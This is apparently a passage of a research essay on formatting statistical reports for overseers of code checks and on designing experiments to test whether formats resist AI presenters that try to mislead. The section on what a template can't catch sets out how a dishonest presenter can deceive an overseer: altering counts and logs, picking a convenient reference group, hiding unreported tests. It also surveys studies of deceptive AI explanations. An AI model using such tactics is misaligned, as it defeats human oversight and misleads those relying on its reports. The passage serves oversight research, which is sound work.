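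The evidence for including the base rate and the counts comes mostly from natural-frequency experiments, which usually presented the two together. The uncertainty range is a Wilson interval, like the earlier one for the true positive rate. The range matters if the project blocks any change with more than a 5% chance of a fault. The best estimate is above 5%, but the range extends below it, so 1,000 logged changes are too few to establish whether the chance exceeds the limit. Wang and colleagues report that stating statistical uncertainty may slightly reduce people's trust in a number, but may not reduce their trust in its source.

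Wang and colleagues also suggest leaving cells visibly empty where evidence is missing. A blank may not be enough, since people in the Drug Facts Box experiment made better choices after reading *why* the missing evidence mattered. The entry on severity could therefore add that the 8 faults might have been anything from spelling mistakes to security holes.

The raw data matter because the AI judges in Kumar and colleagues' study were much better at telling good claims from bad ones when they could see the source. An overseer can also use the log for random checks.

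Nobody has tested the whole template on people or AI judges. Items that help individually might not help when combined, and the review of medicine information describes an experiment with 1,119 adults in which extra verbal context reduced their understanding of side effects. So it seems sensible to put the decision and "8 of 103" at the top and everything else below.

### Adjusting the template

Counts suit the code check but may not be the best choice for comparing two treatments. The *Annals of Internal Medicine* trial that Gigerenzer criticised tested versions of the Drug Facts Box. In it, percentages alone worked as well as percentages with frequencies, and sometimes better. A report comparing the faults that reach customers with and without the check could therefore use percentages.

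When a report combines several pieces of evidence, it should also give likelihood ratios, which helped more students than natural frequencies did in Schulz and colleagues' two-test problem. The ratio for each new result has to account for the earlier results. Suppose the first check flags 8 faulty changes and 95 sound ones, and a second check flags 7 of those 8 and 60 of those 95. The second check's likelihood ratio among those changes is 7/8 divided by 60/95, or about 1.4. A change flagged by both checks has a 10% chance of being faulty (7 of 67). A presenter that treated the checks as independent and equally accurate would report 41%. If the log has the joint counts, the template should include them too.

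An AI overseer should probably get a table instead of a chart. This is an inference from Mahbub and colleagues' experiment, in which extracted data helped most models with misleading charts. The template for an AI overseer should also leave out descriptions of how carefully the presenter worked, since these made some AI overseers reject sound work more often.

For people with weak number skills, the template could add the grid of 1,000 squares with the flagged changes ringed. It should still include the counts, because the evidence that pictures improve on well-presented numbers is mixed. An organisation can test its own version cheaply with online surveys that randomly assign people to different formats, as Wang and colleagues recommend.

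### What a template can't catch

A careful liar can fill in the template without leaving any inconsistency. To report 9 false alarms instead of 95, a presenter need only raise the number of unflagged sound changes from 895 to 981, which keeps the total at 1,000. If the presenter also altered the log to match, 86 of its entries would be wrong. An overseer who checked 29 entries at random would have about a 93% chance of finding at least one of them, provided they could verify each entry against another source.

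Choosing a convenient reference group is harder to detect because every entry can be true. Suppose 20 of the 103 flagged changes came from new employees, and 4 of those were faulty. Another 40 came from an automatic updating tool, and 1 of those was faulty. If a new employee makes a change with that tool, the presenter can truthfully report either a 20% or a 2.5% chance of a fault. The project can prevent this by deciding which group to use before the presenter sees the results. The base-rate line also helps an overseer who knows roughly how often changes are faulty.

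A template also can't reveal tests that the presenter ran and did not report. Suppose a presenter wants to block a sound change and runs 20 independent checks, each with the code check's false positive rate. It has an 87% chance of getting at least one flag, which it can report with accurate counts. The template's line for other checks depends on the presenter's honesty unless the project logs every run automatically. Medicine has the same problem, since journals are more likely to publish favourable trials. FDA reviewers are better placed than journal readers because they also see the unpublished trials in a company's application.

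A clear template may make weak evidence look stronger. In the mifepristone trial, women who read the clearest text gave the highest ratings to the scientific evidence on the drug's safety and effectiveness, although all three texts were about the same drug. Those ratings may have been justified, but official approval can create unjustified confidence. Wang and colleagues cite surveys in which physicians often wrongly assumed that FDA approval meant the evidence was robust. An overseer might similarly trust a report too much because every line of an official template is complete, though neither the trial nor the surveys involved AI.

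## How could one test whether a format resists manipulation?

A test of whether a format resists manipulation has to vary the format and whether the presenter is trying to inform or mislead, independently of each other, and measure readers' accuracy in every combination. Counting correct answers about an honest report, as the usual test does, isn't enough, because a format can raise accuracy when the presenter is honest and lower it when the presenter is dishonest. For example, a bare count such as "8 of 103" is easy to read, but a dishonest presenter can easily replace it with a count from another project.

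Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) used such a design with the now outdated GPT-3 in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. They had 1,192 Americans rate the truth of 20 headlines or trivia statements, read an AI's feedback, and revise their ratings if they wished. Some people saw only a verdict of "true" or "false", and others also saw an explanation. About half of the feedback was deceptive. Deceptive explanations misled people more than deceptive verdicts alone did and were more persuasive than honest explanations, which an experiment with only an honest AI could not have shown.

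*Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) collected 2,400 human judgments of true and false claims in several wordings. The wording affected how often people accepted false claims but had no reliable effect on how often they accepted true ones. This is weak evidence because the effect on false claims was barely statistically significant and may not differ from the effect on true ones. Neither study varied how numbers were presented, and nobody appears to have varied both the number format and the presenter's aims in one experiment.

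### The experiment

Each problem concerns an invented code check and a log of past changes. In one problem, the log holds 2,000 changes, of which 60 were faulty. The check flagged 45 of the faulty changes and 97 of the 1,940 sound ones. It has now flagged a new change, and the project blocks any change with more than a 20% chance of a fault. Of the 142 past changes that the check flagged, 45 (32%) were faulty, so the right verdict is to block the new one. The right verdict is to block in half of the problems and to approve in the other half.

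Calculating the correct answers from a log avoids arguments about what is true. Flight recorders are bright orange, but an example in the paper by Danry and colleagues gives black as the true color of a plane's black box and labels the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive.

An AI presenter sees the whole log. The overseer sees only the presenter's report and the share of past changes that were faulty. Honest presenters have to lead the overseer to the right verdict, and misleading ones to the wrong verdict. A program checks every figure against the log and sends back any report with an error. Without this check, the experiment might mostly measure lying, since the AI advisors in the study by Jones and colleagues made false statements more often than misleading ones.

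Presenters may mislead without being told to. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave models six facts, three favourable and three adverse, and changed only the instruction. One version was neutral, and the other named an institution's goal, such as increasing enrolment. Across 12 model configurations, the goal rarely changed which facts the models included, but it more often led them to move favourable facts forward and soften the wording, as when a maximum of $8,900 becomes "just $8,900". A third group of presenters could therefore receive such a goal and no instruction to mislead. *JANUS* measured the summaries but not their effect on readers, which this experiment would measure.

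The researchers then compare four ways of writing the report:

- The presenter chooses any true figures and any wording.
- The presenter completes one sentence, "__ of __ flagged changes were faulty", and picks the group of changes it describes.
- The presenter fills in the full template.
- A program fills in the template from the log, and the presenter adds comments.

Some overseers get no report, as a baseline. Each of the others gets one kind of report, from both honest and misleading presenters in random order. They know that some presenters mislead, but not which ones. People and weaker AI models get the same problems.

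A test would need about 340 independent judgments in each group to detect a difference between 62% and 72% correct verdicts. Repeated judgments of the same problem are not independent. Chen and colleagues collected 4,551 judgments in their restaurant experiment, but these came from only 19 tasks, so they based their statistics on the tasks. Writing several hundred problems would be better than running a few problems many times.

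A format may resist manipulation only because presenters have never used it. The test therefore gives every presenter, honest or misleading, the same number of practice rounds with each format. Presenters see which reports worked and revise their approach, then face different overseers in the final test. Comparing results from before and after practice would show how much of a format's protection depends on presenters being new to it. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) offers a model for presenters that adapt within rules. Its AI prosecutor chooses evidence and framing each round, with 31 permitted strategies and 11 forbidden ones.

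### Scoring the formats

The simplest measure is the share of correct verdicts, separately for honest and misleading presenters. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose another, the agent score difference. It compares how far a judge believes a system that argues for the true answer with how far the judge believes one that argues for the false answer:

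score difference = log(belief in the true answer) − log(belief in the false answer)

The judge assigns the two probabilities in separate conversations, so they need not add up to 1. If the judge gives a truthful system's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying system's answer 0.6, the natural logs of these probabilities differ by about 0.29. This difference measures how much a system gains by telling the truth.

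Their example of a judge who believes everything shows why overall accuracy can mislead. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. The trusting judge would therefore be right more than 90% of the time, but the score difference would be zero because a lie would work as well as the truth.

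The results below are invented. The last column treats the share of overseers a presenter wins over as the judge's belief.

| Report | Correct verdicts, honest presenter | Correct verdicts, misleading presenter | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Presenter chooses freely | 80% | 35% | 0.21 |
| One sentence of counts | 90% | 45% | 0.49 |
| Template, presenter fills it in | 82% | 62% | 0.77 |
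| Template, program fills it in | 80% | 72% | 1.05 |

Here the single sentence is the easiest to understand, but it is worse than no report when the presenter is misleading. The template filled in by a program is the most resistant to manipulation, and it produces more correct verdicts overall than the sentence if misleading presenters write more than about 27% of the reports. Below that share, the sentence produces more, but the template may still be safer if the mistakes a misleading presenter wants are especially harmful.

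The score difference also rises when overseers become more distrustful, so it can't replace the other columns. An overseer who was right with 60% of honest presenters and 90% of misleading ones would score 1.79. With equal numbers of each, that overseer would be right 75% of the time, slightly below the accuracy for the last template in the table.

In all such tests, the misleading systems are only acting on instructions, a limit that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge. A model may mislead less effectively than it could, which would make every format look resistant. The row where presenters choose freely is a partial check, because misleading presenters who can't fool overseers even there are too weak to test the templates.

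### Asking overseers what they believe

A verdict shows only which side of the 20% limit an overseer is on. Morrison and colleagues give advice on measuring beliefs more finely. They wrote it for research on expert witnesses, but most of it applies to this experiment.

One recommendation is to ask the same person for odds before and after seeing the evidence. Dividing the second odds by the first gives the effective likelihood ratio. Some earlier studies took the "before" figure from a different group. The answer should have no upper limit, because a scale from 0 to 100 discourages answers such as 0.1 or 99.9. An overseer could instead type a number of 1 or more into one of two boxes, "times more likely to be faulty" or "times more likely to be sound".

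The starting odds should be far from even, so that the prosecutor's fallacy doesn't happen to give the right answer. In the example problem, the odds of a fault start at about 1 to 32 and the flag's likelihood ratio is 15. The correct final odds are about 1 to 2, but a reader who commits the fallacy will answer 15 to 1.

Morrison and colleagues prefer odds to percentages because odds are easier to update, though one reviewer objected that people know percentages better. Schulz and colleagues found that many of the students they tested misread odds, so overseers should practise on an unrelated example first.

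The evidence should also vary in strength and direction. Researchers need at least two likelihood ratios below 100 and two above 450 to test whether people treat all values on one side of a threshold alike. They should include evidence that a change is sound, such as the absence of a flag, which in the example is 3.8 times more likely if the change is sound than if it is faulty. The background story should be short, because incidental details can alter how much weight people give a number.

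Overseers who give a report little weight may have misunderstood it or distrusted it. To distinguish misunderstanding from distrust, Morrison and colleagues suggest asking overseers how credible the source seems, and what the odds would be if they applied Bayes' rule to the reported figure. Someone who answers "1 to 2" to the second question but whose own odds stay at 1 to 32 has understood the report but not believed it. The distinction matters even more here than in research on honest experts, because distrust is the right response to a misleading presenter.

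### When a verdict should change

An AI overseer can give steady answers without using the numbers at all. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit changes only the wording, and change it when an edit alters the claim's scope or strength. The paper defines S as the share of wording edits after which the verdict stays the same, and R as the share of meaningful edits after which it changes.

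In one test, seven AI judges assessed whether claims went beyond their evidence. S averaged 0.945, while R, the rate at which judges noticed meaningful edits, averaged 0.319. The most responsive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed more than two in five of these edits. The judges noticed more often when an edit made a claim cover more cases (0.383) than when it made the claim more certain (0.262). They noticed least often when an edit removed a hedge such as "may" (0.210).

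Neither number means much alone. A judge that always gives the same verdict has a perfect S and an R of zero, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has an S of zero and a perfect R. A judge can also raise one number and lower the other by changing its verdict more or less readily. The researchers therefore asked the judges for graded scores, set the cut-offs themselves, and compared the judges only where S was at least 0.90.

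Both conditions apply naturally to numbers, although these judges read claims in words, so low responsiveness to numbers is only a guess. For the example problem with its 20% limit, the edits could be:

| Edit to the report | Correct chance of a fault | Verdict should |
|---|---|---|
| "45 of 142 flagged changes were faulty" becomes "97 of 142 were sound" | 32% | Stay at "block" |
| The counts become percentages | 32% | Stay at "block" |
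| False alarms rise from 97 to 291 | 13% | Change to "approve" |
| Faulty changes fall from 60 to 20 in 2,000, with the same test rates | 13% | Change to "approve" |

If a format produces a low S, a presenter can steer the overseer by rewording the report. If R is low, the overseer is hardly using the figures. The last edit is especially useful when the report gives percentages, because it then changes only the base rate, from 3% to 1%, and an overseer who ignores base rates will not react.

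A log ten times as long with the same proportions leaves the best estimate at 32%, so the verdict should stay the same if the decision rule uses only that estimate. If the rule requires a certain level of confidence, the larger sample could rightly change the verdict.

People have to decide which edits to a verbal claim should matter. Three annotators read 478 edited pairs, and only 342 edits worked as intended and passed the agreement rules. Some padding meant to be neutral, such as "as is well known", added a claim. Bayes' rule can settle most numerical cases, but researchers would still need people to check words such as "only".

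### How the test itself could mislead

An AI overseer may solve a famous problem from memory, whatever the format. This experiment should therefore not use the figures from the earlier code check, which come from a standard medical problem that researchers have reprinted for decades. Remembered answers can also make a judge less accurate. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge without a source became 14.5 percentage points more accurate when they also removed the question, apparently because the question had led the judge to come up with its own answer and mark against that. Invented checks and fresh numbers reduce the problem, and the group without reports would reveal some of what remains.

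A report's appearance can also reveal whether it is misleading. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, a program that used only surface features such as length and punctuation reproduced 55% to 67% of the preferences in several public benchmarks, where guessing would give 50%. If misleading reports tend to be longer than honest ones, an overseer could score well without reading the numbers.

Consistency is easy to mistake for correctness, especially on problems with no right answer, like most of those in the framing experiments by Zhang and colleagues. A judge can score perfectly on both S and R and still be wrong. For example, an overseer that always made the wrong choice between approving and blocking a change would get perfect scores, and its errors would show up only on problems with known answers.

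A format can also seem to improve discrimination when it has only made overseers more suspicious. If every misleading presenter argued for approval, an overseer who blocked everything would look perfectly resistant to manipulation. Misleading presenters therefore have to argue for blocking as often as for approval, and researchers should report discrimination and criterion separately for each format.

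The criterion can move in either direction. In the restaurant experiment, detailed accounts of an assistant's work made overseers reject more. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, which tested 14 AI judges on answers about images. Plausible explanations lowered the judges' rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points, with no clear change in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points because the judges also accepted more of the correct answers.

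Cai and colleagues used two controls that could be adapted to number formats. Generic explanations with no relevant content made judges slightly more likely to reject answers. Explanations taken from other questions made judges much more likely to reject answers, and raised the rejection of correct answers by 30.7 points. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge the wrong source document, it flagged more text and caught some real errors by chance. To test a number format this way, one could fill in its template with another check's log. If overseers block as many faulty changes with the irrelevant counts as with the right ones, the template has made them suspicious without informing them.
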